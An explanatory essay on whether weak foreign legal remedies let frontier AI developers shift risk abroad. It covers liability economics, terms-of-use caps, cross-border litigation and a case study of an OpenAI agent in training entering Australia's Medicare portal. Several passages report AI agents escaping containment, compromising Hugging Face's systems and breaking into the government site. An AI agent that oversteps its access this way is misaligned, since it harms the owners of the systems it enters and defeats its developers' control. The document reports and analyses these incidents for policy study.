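# Whether weak foreign remedies let frontier AI developers offload risk onto other countries

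## How could weak remedies abroad change what an AI developer does?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most have their headquarters in the United States, but people across much of the world use their products. Someone harmed by one of those products may want a remedy, which can mean compensation, a court order, a fine on the company or withdrawal of the product. Their chance of getting one depends heavily on where they live. In the developer's home country, where the company has its staff and money, a local court can hear the case and collect what it awards. In a host country, where people use the product or suffer the harm, the company may have no office and no assets to seize, and the regulator may lack the staff to investigate a foreign firm.

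Few people dispute that this gap exists. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke describes systems operating across borders "with no accountability to the populations they affect". He gives the example of cancer-detection software that was trained on patients in rich countries and misdiagnoses patients elsewhere. He attributes much of the problem to the spread of a new technology across the world without shared standards, and not to bad faith alone.

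A stronger claim is that the gap in remedies changes what developers do. On this argument, because developers are unlikely to pay for harm in some countries, they expose people there to more risk than they would accept where someone could hold them liable. This would be risk offloading. It doesn't follow from the gap alone, because developers could treat people who have no realistic way to sue exactly as they treat Californians, for reasons unrelated to courts.

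Offloading could take four forms:

1. A developer launches a new product first in countries where remedies are weak, and learns about its faults there.
2. It gives those countries fewer safeguards, a safeguard being any measure that lowers the risk of a product, such as a content filter, an age check, testing in the local language or human review.
3. It corrects a known fault there later than it does elsewhere.
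4. It spends less on preventing accidents during development, because some of the people whom an accident would hurt could never make it pay.

When an accident happens during development, the developer does not choose which country is harmed. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment in which they were running and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious containment failures within a few weeks of one another that summer. Because a developer cannot know in advance whose systems an escaped agent will enter, weak remedies in some countries could only reduce what it spends on containment overall. People in its home country would then bear part of the resulting harm, so comparing one country with another would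 not reveal this form of offloading.

### The chance of having to pay

Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying for it. Economists study it mainly as an incentive. In the standard account, set out in Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), a company that must pay for all the harm it causes will weigh the cost of each precaution against the harm it prevents, and so take the level of care that is best for society. This result depends on the company expecting to pay every time.

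Whether a developer expects that depends on enforcement capacity, a state's practical ability to investigate a company, rule against it and enforce the ruling. Strict law is no substitute for this capacity. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have all drafted comprehensive AI bills with mandatory duties, but nobody can collect money under a draft bill. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that this group had the most demanding obligations in its sample, while countries with larger AI industries preferred voluntary approaches. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) compared 130 countries across two editions and recorded 76 gains in how enforceable their AI rules were, 67 of them in the Global North. Most countries of the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, have only non-binding guidance. In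 *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue that the problem is more a lack of money than of skill, and that nobody across the Global South has either the duty or the budget to hold a deployed AI system to account.

A single inequality ties this to the developer's decision. Suppose a company counts only money. It adds a safeguard in a country when

C < p × H × D

Here C is the cost of the safeguard in that country, H the number of harms it averts, D the loss from each harm, and p the chance that the company pays for the loss. H × D is the safeguard's value to society. Multiplying by p gives the expected liability the safeguard saves the company, which is the only part of the benefit that affects its finances.

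An invented example shows how the company's decision depends on p, the share of losses it expects to pay. A chatbot has 10 million users in a host country. A safeguard would cost $2 million, or 20 cents a user, and would prevent 40 serious harms, each with a loss of $500,000, for a total of $20 million. The company adds the safeguard only if p exceeds 10%, because 10% of $20 million is $2 million. If p is 30%, leaving it out would cost the company an expected $6 million, so adding it saves $4 million. If p is 2%, leaving it out costs an expected $400,000, so the company saves $1.6 million by doing without, and the 40 victims bear about $19.6 million of losses between them. This could happen without anyone at the company wishing them ill, if the legal department estimates exposure country by country and the product team ranks its work by exposure.

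A p of 2% is plausible because p is the product of several chances. The victim has to trace the harm to the product, find a lawyer, persuade a court to take the case, win it, and then enforce the judgment against a company whose assets are elsewhere. If each of those five steps has a 50% chance of success, p is about 3%. It can be low in rich countries too. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, and it raised awkward questions about which court had jurisdiction (legal power) over the company and whose law applied.

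Equivalently, the company adds a safeguard only when H × D ÷ C is greater than 1 ÷ p. If p is 30%, a safeguard must prevent more than $3.33 of harm for each dollar spent, and if p is 2%, more than $50. Companies should therefore adopt cheap and very effective safeguards almost everywhere, and differences between countries should appear among safeguards that are worthwhile but expensive. Shavell proposes multiplying damages by 1 ÷ p when injurers often escape liability. At 2%, a $500,000 loss would lead to an award of $25 million. Few courts would consider that, and it would change nothing if the obstacle were collecting the money.

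In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish defendants who often escape court from defendants who cannot pay in full. Escaping court reduces expected payments by the same proportion whatever the size of the harm, while inability to pay caps them. Weak courts mostly have the proportional effect that p describes. But a court that can seize only local assets, such as $5 million in a subsidiary's bank account, in effect imposes a cap, even on a company worth hundreds of billions. Such a company still has reason to prevent small harms in that country but much less reason to prevent large ones.

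The inequality also assumes that the company pays for whatever harm it causes, but in most accident cases courts ask whether it was negligent. Under textbook negligence, a company that omits a required safeguard pays for every harm, including those the safeguard would not have stopped. If the chatbot caused 100 harms without the safeguard and 60 with it, the company would face $50 million of potential claims, and the threshold for p would drop from 10% to 4%. Real courts usually ask whether the omission caused the particular injury. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that when the model includes this question, negligence does no better than strict liability against defendants who escape court, so the threshold returns to 10%.

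The same arithmetic applies to timing. If launching before testing ends would earn the company an extra $1 million in the host country and cause 40 extra harms of the same size, the company launches early if p is 2% and waits if p is 30%. Courts also find launch decisions harder to police than missing safeguards. As Shavell explains, courts deciding negligence cases look at how carefully someone acted and largely ignore how much of the activity they undertook, so a company that meets the standard of care has little legal reason to hold back.

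### What weakens the mechanism

A safeguard often costs a lot to build and very little to copy. Suppose that $1.9 million of the $2 million pays for building the chatbot's safeguard and $100,000 for extending it to one more country. Once the developer has built it for the home market, the threshold in the host country falls from 10% to 0.5%, and people there get the safeguard even if p is only 2%. This is a serious objection to the idea that weak foreign remedies let developers offload risk, at least for protections that sit inside a model and go wherever the model goes. It applies less to testing in the local language or to reviewers who understand local politics, because most of that cost recurs in each country. It also applies less to safeguards that drive users away. An age check that loses customers reduces revenue in every market, and a developer can avoid that loss by geoblocking,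 which means switching a product or feature on or off according to the user's country.

Treating people differently also has drawbacks. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* But location is much easier to check than nationality, so the episode is weak evidence that developers cannot sort users by country. The watermark that Anthropic put into Claude's text to comply with the EU's AI Act, which makes the model slightly more likely to choose certain words, may be a better example of a safeguard spreading. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thought it looked broader than the law required.

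Reputation also gives companies a reason to take care. Shavell notes that if customers knew exactly how risky a product was, they would pay less for a dangerous one, and companies would take proper care without any liability. If r is the business the company loses with each harm, the condition becomes C < H × (p × D + r). In the chatbot example, averting one harm costs $50,000. At a p of 2%, expected liability is $10,000 per harm, so the company adds the safeguard if each harm also costs it more than $40,000 in sales. One widely reported death might cost it many times that amount. But forty frauds that nobody connects with the chatbot would cost it no sales, and people who are not customers, such as the subject of a fake image, cannot take their business elsewhere.

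News of a harm also has to reach someone who can act on it. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describe users in the Global South who complain to regional offices whose staff handle sales or local operations, while the people responsible for trustworthy AI work at headquarters, often in the United States. A developer organised this way could be slow to correct faults abroad even if it never weighed the cost.

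Home-country law can also raise p, however weak the host country's courts are. If the 40 victims could sue in the developer's home country with a 15% chance of collecting, the safeguard would again pay for itself. The June order to Anthropic showed how quickly a home government can change what a developer offers abroad. But Washington gave that order on national security and cybersecurity grounds, which doesn't show that it would use the same power on behalf of foreign victims.

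### Rules that reach only the local deployer

A host country that cannot reach the developer may still be able to regulate the deployer, the local business that builds on the developer's model. Tran's example is a Southeast Asian firm that makes a medical chatbot from one of Meta's openly available Llama models. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the firm's liability is fairly clear, but Meta's is unsettled. Regulating the firm seems a sensible second-best option.

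*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a mild safety rule aimed only at deployers can leave the product less safe than no rule at all. The paper, by researchers at Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 20 July 2026 (Yildirim, 2026, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*).

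In the simplest version of the model, safety is a single number that starts at zero. A regulator announces a minimum. The developer raises safety, then the deployer raises it further and sells the product. Each company's cost is the square of the amount it adds. Customers pay more for a safer product, and revenue equals the final safety level. The two companies share that revenue. If they share it equally and no rule applies, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5.

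Now the regulator requires the deployer to bring the product's safety to 0.49. This lowers safety from the 0.5 that the market was already delivering, because the developer stops contributing. The developer can see that if it adds nothing, the deployer must reach 0.49 alone or give up the product. Reaching 0.49 costs the deployer 0.240 and its share of the revenue is 0.245, so it does so, and the developer saves its whole safety budget. The table gives the results of the model's equations for this and some other rules, with revenue shared equally.

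| Rule | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in this case. Below 0.375 the developer earns more by carrying on as before, and above 0.5 the rule raises safety. The bottom row shows a more hopeful result. Each company would do more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and a rule that binds both gives them that assurance. Neither result depends on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that some low minimum backfires whenever the companies share revenue and costs take this form. In a later version, they extend the proof to companies that also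 invest in performance, provided that the market alone would lead them to invest something in safety.

The model assumes that the developer moves first and correctly predicts the deployer's response, that both care only about profit, and that customers reward safety. The regulator punishes violations strictly, so "weak" refers to a low minimum requirement, at or below what the market would have delivered, rather than poor enforcement. The model has no lawsuits and only one jurisdiction. Laufer himself writes in Fast Company Middle East that it does not measure any existing law and cannot show whether policymakers should choose liability, audits or taxes.

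The result applies across a border only if the host country can police its deployers but not the foreign developer, which is plausible enough, and if the developer adjusts its work to that country. A company selling one model to deployers in a hundred countries is unlikely to cut its central safety research because Kenya has set a minimum standard for Kenyan apps, but it might well leave the Swahili testing to Kenyan deployers. Where nobody enforces the rule against deployers either, the effect vanishes, because the developer can no longer count on them to fill the gap. The inequality with p is the better guide to those countries.

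### Other reasons for uneven treatment

Countries with weak remedies differ from the United States in many other ways, and several of those differences would lead a developer to treat people there differently even if p were the same everywhere, because they change the other terms in the inequality. A larger market raises H, because the same safeguard protects more people. An unfamiliar language raises C. Low wages can lower D by reducing what a court awards for an injury. Worse protection in one country therefore does not by itself show that weak remedies are the cause.

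Some of the best-known failures abroad look more like the result of gaps in data than of decisions about risk. Anthony and colleagues describe how Tanzania's government, with more than 95% of its roads only partially paved, tried to use AI to plan road maintenance and found that existing algorithms had been trained on smooth American and European roads. They also cite commercial software in US healthcare whose racial bias more than halved the number of Black patients it identified for extra care. If missing data is the cause, people whom the data leaves out should fare badly in the home country too, as these patients did despite having access to American courts.

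The rival explanations make different predictions, which the table sets beside those of risk offloading.

| Explanation | Where products launch first | Where safeguards are thinnest | A comparison that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak remedies | Where victims are least likely to collect | In the same countries, mainly for safeguards with high local costs | Two markets alike in size, income and language get different treatment because their courts differ |
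| Market size | Where total revenue is highest | In small markets | A small country with strong courts waits as long as a small country with weak ones |
| Price | Where enough people will pay | On free or cheap versions, in every country | Free users at home get the same thin protection as free users abroad |
| Language cost | Where people speak languages the product already handles | In languages with little training data | A Swahili speaker gets the same protection in London as in Nairobi |
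| Product readiness | Usually at home, then wherever payment systems and local testing are in place | In new products everywhere, with gaps closing as the product matures | Early test markets resemble the home country, whatever their courts are like |

Product readiness and weak remedies push launch order in opposite directions, so launch dates are useful evidence. But a developer may reach a strict country late because the paperwork takes time, which would produce the same launch order as offloading. Comparing the product across countries might distinguish the two. If the developer used the delay to add safeguards that earlier countries never received, liability or regulation probably played a part. If the identical product arrived six months later, the delay protected nobody, except perhaps by letting people elsewhere find its faults first.

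## What stops a person harmed abroad from getting a remedy?

Legal rules determine p, the chance that a developer pays for a harm abroad. To see how, suppose a woman in Accra asks a chatbot whether she can safely take two medicines together, and it wrongly says yes. She spends two weeks in hospital, loses her job and puts her losses at $20,000. The developer is based in California and has no office, staff or bank account in Ghana.

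She at least knows which product misled her. When a bank, an employer or a police force uses AI to assess someone, that person may never learn that they have anything to complain about. This happens in rich countries too. Pittsburgh had used crime-prediction software for 20 months before residents found out from a paper that university researchers published in October 2018.

### The terms she accepted

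To open an account, the woman accepted the developer's terms of use. As far as the law allows, these settle whom she can sue, where, under which law and for how much, and they vary with where she lives. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover most of the world, including the United States, while its *Europe Terms of Use* cover the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply outside Europe, and European users have separate versions. SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), formerly xAI, makes the Grok chatbot. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) are built around Texas courts, with an added European section. Google (2026) publishes a version for each country, and the table gives the American one.

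| Developer and region | Contracting company | Governing law | Where disputes go | Cap on damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, most countries | OpenAI OpCo, LLC (US) | California | Arbitration, with San Francisco courts for the rest | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more |
| OpenAI, EEA and Switzerland | OpenAI Ireland Ltd | User's own country | User's local courts | No fixed sum for consumers |
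| Anthropic, most countries | Anthropic, PBC (US) | California | San Francisco courts | Six months' fees or $100 |
| Anthropic, EEA and Switzerland | Anthropic Ireland, Limited | Ireland, or local law in a local court | Irish or local courts | Six months' fees or €100, but no cap for death or injury through negligence |
| Google, United States | Google LLC (US) | California | Courts of Santa Clara County, California | 12 months' fees or $200 |
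| SpaceXSI, most countries | SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC (US) | Texas | Courts in two Texas counties, or arbitration if that choice fails | All fees paid or $100 |
| SpaceXSI, EEA, Switzerland and UK | SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC (US) | Ireland, plus the user's own mandatory consumer law | Irish courts | No fixed sum for consumers |

Google's *Privacy & Terms* pages show that it deals with EEA users through Google Ireland Limited, and its European terms have long let consumers sue in their home courts. OpenAI gives British users their local law and courts, but their contract is with the American company. Anthropic gives them English law and UK courts but caps its liability at £100, except for death or injury caused by negligence.

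The caps are tiny compared with the losses from a serious injury. Someone who had paid $20 a month for two years could recover at most $240 from OpenAI, $120 from Anthropic and $480 from SpaceXSI. On a free account, the woman in Accra would get $100 towards her $20,000. If a $100 cap held for all 40 victims in the earlier chatbot example, the developer would owe them a total of $4,000 for losses of $20 million.

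Courts often refuse to enforce caps like these, because all the developers limit their liability only as far as the law permits, and many legal systems don't let a company cap what it owes for physical injury. Google and SpaceXSI also make exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, though a wrong answer about medicines may be neither. But a cap can deter a claim before it reaches a judge, because a lawyer in Accra who sees a $100 limit has to decide whether to spend months finding out if it is valid.

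OpenAI's terms also send most disputes to arbitration, where a private adjudicator replaces the judge. Small claims courts are an exception. New users have 30 days to opt out. Anyone who doesn't must first spend up to 60 days trying to settle informally, and must bring the claim individually, not as part of a class action. If the same lawyers file 25 or more similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company hears them in batches of up to 50, so claimants can share some of the cost.

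Arbitration has one advantage for a foreign claimant. The hearing takes place by video where possible, and US courts readily enforce an American arbitrator's award against an American company, so she would not need to get a Ghanaian judgment recognised. She would still need someone who could argue a medical case under California law for a share of $20,000.

The general version of Anthropic's terms has no arbitration clause, but users waive any claims under the laws of other jurisdictions. SpaceXSI's users must bring federal claims within one year and state claims within two years and a day. If a court in the user's country refuses to enforce the choice of Texas, the dispute goes to confidential arbitration in English in Tarrant County, so the user still does not get a hearing at home. People who use Grok inside the social network X come under X's own terms, which also bar class actions in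 many cases and cap liability at $100 per dispute, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

These differences show that the developers' legal departments adjust their terms to the strength of local law. EU consumer law makes it very hard to force a consumer into a distant court, and Europeans can use nearby ones. This protection covers only consumers, so a European who uses OpenAI's services for business is subject to California law, San Francisco courts and the $100 cap. Outside Europe, Anthropic gives a seven-day right to cancel a subscription to residents of Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Taiwan, where the law requires one. This is good evidence about contracts but weaker evidence about safeguards, which different people build for different reasons.

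### When the victim never signed

Terms of use bind the people who accept them. A person who is defamed in a chatbot's output, or whose face appears in a fake image, may never have opened an account. Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whose abandoned claim is described above, was in this position. He had helped to expose a bribery scandal, and ChatGPT's answers falsely stated that he had gone to prison for it. In March 2023 his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error or face a defamation suit.

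Hood's case looked strong. The damage to his reputation happened in Australia, where defamation law favours claimants, and no cap or arbitration clause stood in his way. Tran puts such cases among the simplest AI harms, because the victim is easy to identify and the loss fairly easy to measure. Insurers have begun to offer cover for them. But Hood would have needed an American court to collect from OpenAI's assets. The SPEECH Act of 2010 bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as strongly as the US Constitution does or the claimant would also have won under American law.

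Mark Walters, an American radio host with much the same complaint as Hood, sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial. Hood's lack of access to an American court may therefore have hurt him less than it seems.

### Suing at home

If the woman in Accra ignores the terms and sues in Ghana, the court must first decide whether it has jurisdiction. Many courts accept a case against a foreign company when the harm happened on their territory. The court may then have to decide whether to enforce the clause requiring her to bring her claim in California. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce a similar clause in Facebook's terms against a woman in British Columbia, partly because Facebook had written the contract and she could not negotiate it. Kenyan courts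 have also accepted cases against Meta over its objection that it is a foreign company.

ANI, an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024 for training ChatGPT on its articles and attributing invented stories to it. OpenAI replied that the court had no jurisdiction because the company had no office in India and kept its training data on servers elsewhere. It also said it could not delete the data, because US law required it to preserve the data for lawsuits there. The court appointed two independent advisers, and both thought it had jurisdiction. In August 2025 OpenAI announced plans for an office in New Delhi, which would weaken its jurisdiction argument in a new case. At the end of 2025, more than a year after ANI sued, the court had still not ruled. Most individuals, unlike a news agency, could not pay lawyers through a year of preliminary argument.

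**Serving papers.** The claimant has to deliver the court documents to the developer by a method that is valid under both countries' laws. An international convention on service abroad makes this fairly routine between its member states. Elsewhere the documents may have to pass through diplomatic channels, which can take many months. Skipping these steps is risky because an American court can later refuse to enforce the judgment if the company did not receive proper notice.

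**Choosing the law.** In *Private Law Challenges of AI-Generated Content in Cross-Border Digital Markets*, Pathak (2026) imagines an Indian who uses a model trained in the United States and hosted in China to make a deepfake that defames a French citizen. Each of those countries has rules that would lead its judges to some law, so Pathak goes too far in concluding that no country's law governs liability. But the judges might pick different laws, so the claimant cannot know at the outset whether she must prove negligence or only a defect, or whether the cap will stand. The woman in Accra has a simpler problem than Pathak's French citizen. She would argue for the law of the place where she was injured, and the developer would argue for the law in its terms.

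**Getting evidence.** She can save her conversation, but the rest of the proof is in California. To show negligence she would need the developer's test results, its records of similar complaints and perhaps the version of the model that answered her, which it may have replaced since. A Ghanaian judge can order the company to hand these over but has little means of compelling it. A US federal statute, Section 1782, lets people involved in foreign cases ask an American court to order someone in its district to produce evidence. That court may refuse, and she would have to pay a US lawyer to apply.

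Official investigators face a milder version of the problem. According to OpenAI's (2024) policy on requests from police and government agencies, its American company, which operates under US law, serves most users, and its Irish company serves those in the EEA and Switzerland. An agency must send its request to the company that serves the user, so a Ghanaian agency deals with a company under American law, while a German agency deals with one in the EU.

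**Winning.** If the developer defends the case, it will argue that she should have asked a pharmacist. OpenAI's terms state that users rely on its answers at their own risk and should not treat them as a substitute for professional advice. She must also prove that the combination of medicines caused her illness and that she would not have taken them together without the chatbot's answer. If the developer stays away, the court may rule for her by default, but she would still have to collect from a company that has no property in Ghana.

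### Collecting the money

The woman would have to ask an American court to recognise her judgment, which means giving it effect in the United States. Most American states, including California, recognise foreign awards of compensation fairly readily. They make exceptions, for instance if the foreign courts were not impartial, the court that ruled lacked jurisdiction or the company had no fair notice. The clause sending disputes to San Francisco could also prevent recognition, because a California court may refuse to recognise a judgment from a court that the parties had agreed not to use.

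Fines are harder to collect than compensation because American courts generally don't enforce another country's penalties. Clearview AI is an example, though it is a small New York company and not a frontier developer. It copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and built a search tool that it sells to police forces. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. None of these regulators is known to have collected any of the €95.7 million total. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, arguing that Europe's regulators had found no way to enforce their fines and bans.

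The UK also fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022, and this time the company appealed. It argued that British data protection law did not cover the activities of its clients, which were foreign police and government agencies. A tribunal agreed and overturned the fine in October 2023. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 and sent the case back. It therefore took the regulator more than three years to establish that it could fine the company.

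In the United States, by contrast, people sued Clearview under state privacy laws, chiefly Illinois's strict one, and a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement in March 2025. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the victims received a claim on 23% of the company, which the parties valued at about $52 million. That is poor compensation for people whose faces are in the database, and it depends on the company doing well. European regulators imposed fines totaling far more but are not known to have collected anything.

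Clearview had left the European market and had little to lose there. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have subsidiaries, staff and paying customers in the EU, so a regulator there can enforce its decisions against them. A country where a developer has no assets to seize can still order internet providers to block its service, if it is willing to cut off everyone there who uses it.

### Suing in the developer's own country

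A claim in California avoids most of these difficulties. The court has jurisdiction, the documents are nearby, and a judgment needs no recognition. Lawyers for foreign victims of American companies long preferred this route, but American judges have restricted it over several decades.

One of the main obstacles is *forum non conveniens*, a rule that lets a court with jurisdiction decline a case because another country's court is better placed to hear it. The judge asks whether the other court is an adequate alternative, then weighs factors such as where the witnesses are and which country's laws are at stake. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), which arose from a plane crash in Scotland, the US Supreme Court held that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American's. It also held that a US court should not normally keep a case just because the law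 abroad is less generous to the claimant.

The best-known example began on the night of 2 December 1984, when toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, an American corporation, owned just over half of the Indian company that owned the plant. Victims filed about 145 lawsuits in the United States. India passed a law giving its government the sole right to represent them, and the government also sued in New York, arguing that its own courts could not cope with a case of this size.

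In May 1986 Judge John Keenan in New York decided that Indian courts could handle the Bhopal claims against Union Carbide, and he dismissed the case on three conditions. Union Carbide had to accept the jurisdiction of the Indian courts and give up any defence that the claims were too late. It had to pay any Indian judgment that met basic standards of fairness. And it had to let the claimants collect evidence under the broad American rules. In 1987 an appeals court kept the first condition and removed the other two, partly because New York law already provided for the enforcement of foreign judgments.

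India then sued in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. In February 1989 its Supreme Court approved a settlement of $470 million, before any trial had established who was at fault. Indian authorities eventually paid compensation on more than 570,000 claims, over 5,000 of them for deaths. The settlement averaged about $820 a claim before interest. In 2023 the court rejected the government's request for more money.

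Nobody can know what an American jury would have awarded, and Union Carbide might have won, since it maintained that an Indian worker had sabotaged the plant. But the two sides fought for two years over where to hold the trial, which suggests that both expected the location to make a large difference to how much the company would pay. The Bhopal case ended without a trial, and a 1987 survey of American lawyers by the legal scholar David Robertson found that few cases dismissed on this ground ever reached trial abroad.

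California courts apply the same rule. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), Norwegian and Swedish families sued a Californian manufacturer over failed heart valves. The California Supreme Court upheld an order that put the cases on hold so that the families could sue in Scandinavia. It found that the valves' design and manufacture in California did not outweigh the presence of the patients, doctors and medical records abroad. A developer could make nearly the same argument about the woman in Accra.

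An AI company's own terms of use might stop it from arguing that a foreign user's case belongs in a court abroad. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all name courts in California as the exclusive place for disputes that go to court, so they can hardly argue that those courts are inconvenient. SpaceXSI's general terms go further, since both the user and the company waive any objection to an inconvenient forum. A user may therefore be better placed than the victims of Bhopal to get into an American court, though the liability cap might reduce the claim to $100. Bystanders such as Hood face no cap, but the company is free to argue that their case belongs in their own country.

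### The Alien Tort Statute

Foreigners can bring an ordinary negligence claim in the United States without a special law. For the gravest wrongs, some have used the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets them sue in federal court over violations of international law. It was rarely used until 1980, when an appeals court let a Paraguayan family sue a Paraguayan police official over the torture and death of a young man. Claims against companies followed, including one by Nigerian families against Pfizer over a drug trial.

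The US Supreme Court has since removed most of the Alien Tort Statute's reach. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), it limited claims to a few norms that countries define clearly and accept universally. In *Kiobel* (2013), a case Nigerians brought against Shell, it ruled that the statute does not normally cover conduct abroad. *Jesner* (2018) ended claims against foreign corporations under the statute. In *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021), brought by men who said traffickers had forced them to work on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast as children, the Court held that general corporate decisions made in the United States were not enough to bring the case within the statute.

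In January 2026 the Court agreed to hear *Cisco v. Doe*, on whether the statute covers companies that help others commit abuses. The answer matters to people persecuted by governments using American surveillance software, but not to the woman in Accra, because bad medical advice does not violate international law.

### How much better off are Americans?

If the woman in Accra lived in Ohio, the same terms of use would apply, with the same $100 cap, arbitration clause and ban on class actions, and she would still have to prove that the chatbot caused her illness. But she would have no trouble serving the company with the claim or getting a judgment recognized, and a local lawyer might take the case for a share of the winnings. The earlier calculation of p assumed a 50% chance at each of five steps, which comes to about 3%. If an American can count on a court hearing the case and the company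 paying what it owes, three steps remain and p is 12.5%. On those invented figures, she would be four times as likely to receive anything in Ohio, but would still most probably get nothing.

Americans also have public officials who can sue for them. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. The states accuse the company of advertising its products as safe while they gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

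Five private suits were filed in the same week. One is a proposed class action over children's data. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, filed the other four in San Francisco for individuals who say that OpenAI's products harmed them. It had already brought a dozen cases with other lawyers, and the California courts have combined many of those into one proceeding, so that people who could never afford to investigate OpenAI alone can share the work. OpenAI has yet to answer these accusations at trial, but the suits show that American claimants are getting past the stage at which Hood stopped.

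A state attorney general never accepted OpenAI's terms of use, so the arbitration clause and the cap don't apply to the state's lawsuit, and the victims pay nothing for it. Ghana's government could bring a similar case in its own courts, but it would then have to collect any fine from OpenAI in California, much as European regulators have tried to collect theirs from Clearview. Iowa's lawsuit would not pay the hospital bill of the woman in Accra, but she may gain more from it than from anything she could file herself if it leads OpenAI to change how ChatGPT answers medical questions everywhere.

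## What could Australia do after an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal?

Australia has more enforcement capacity than most host countries. It is rich, its courts and cyber security agencies work well, and OpenAI has customers there whom it would not want to lose. The OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026, so the victim was the state, which could afford lawyers and was not bound by the liability caps in a chatbot's terms of use. If Australia struggled to get a remedy, countries with weaker institutions would probably do worse.

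### What the agent did

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its administrator, Services Australia, ran a website where researchers could look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a weakness in the Medicare site and reached data and files behind the public pages. These details come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order.

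News reports disagree about the date of the access. An Associated Press story from September, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), gives 18 July. The same reporter's November story, ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), gives 18 June. According to documents released to parliament, the access happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so "July" was almost certainly a mistake.

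OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way back in. The information is now public, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called it "not particularly sensitive".

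The model was for internal use only. It was still in training and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The risk therefore came from development, the fourth form of offloading described earlier, rather than from where OpenAI sold its products, so an Australian ban on ChatGPT would not have kept the agent out.

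### How long Australia took to find out

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare site | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |
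| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Apparently nobody knew about the incident for more than half of this time. OpenAI found it only after the July attack on Hugging Face, when it reviewed billions of its agents' test and training runs. It then took 29 days to tell Services Australia. Albanese said that this was far too long and that the way OpenAI gave notice was unacceptable. OpenAI had written to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, which is an odd way for a company to tell a government that its own software has broken in.

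The government was slow as well. No one read the email for almost 36 hours, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it. The documents also show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

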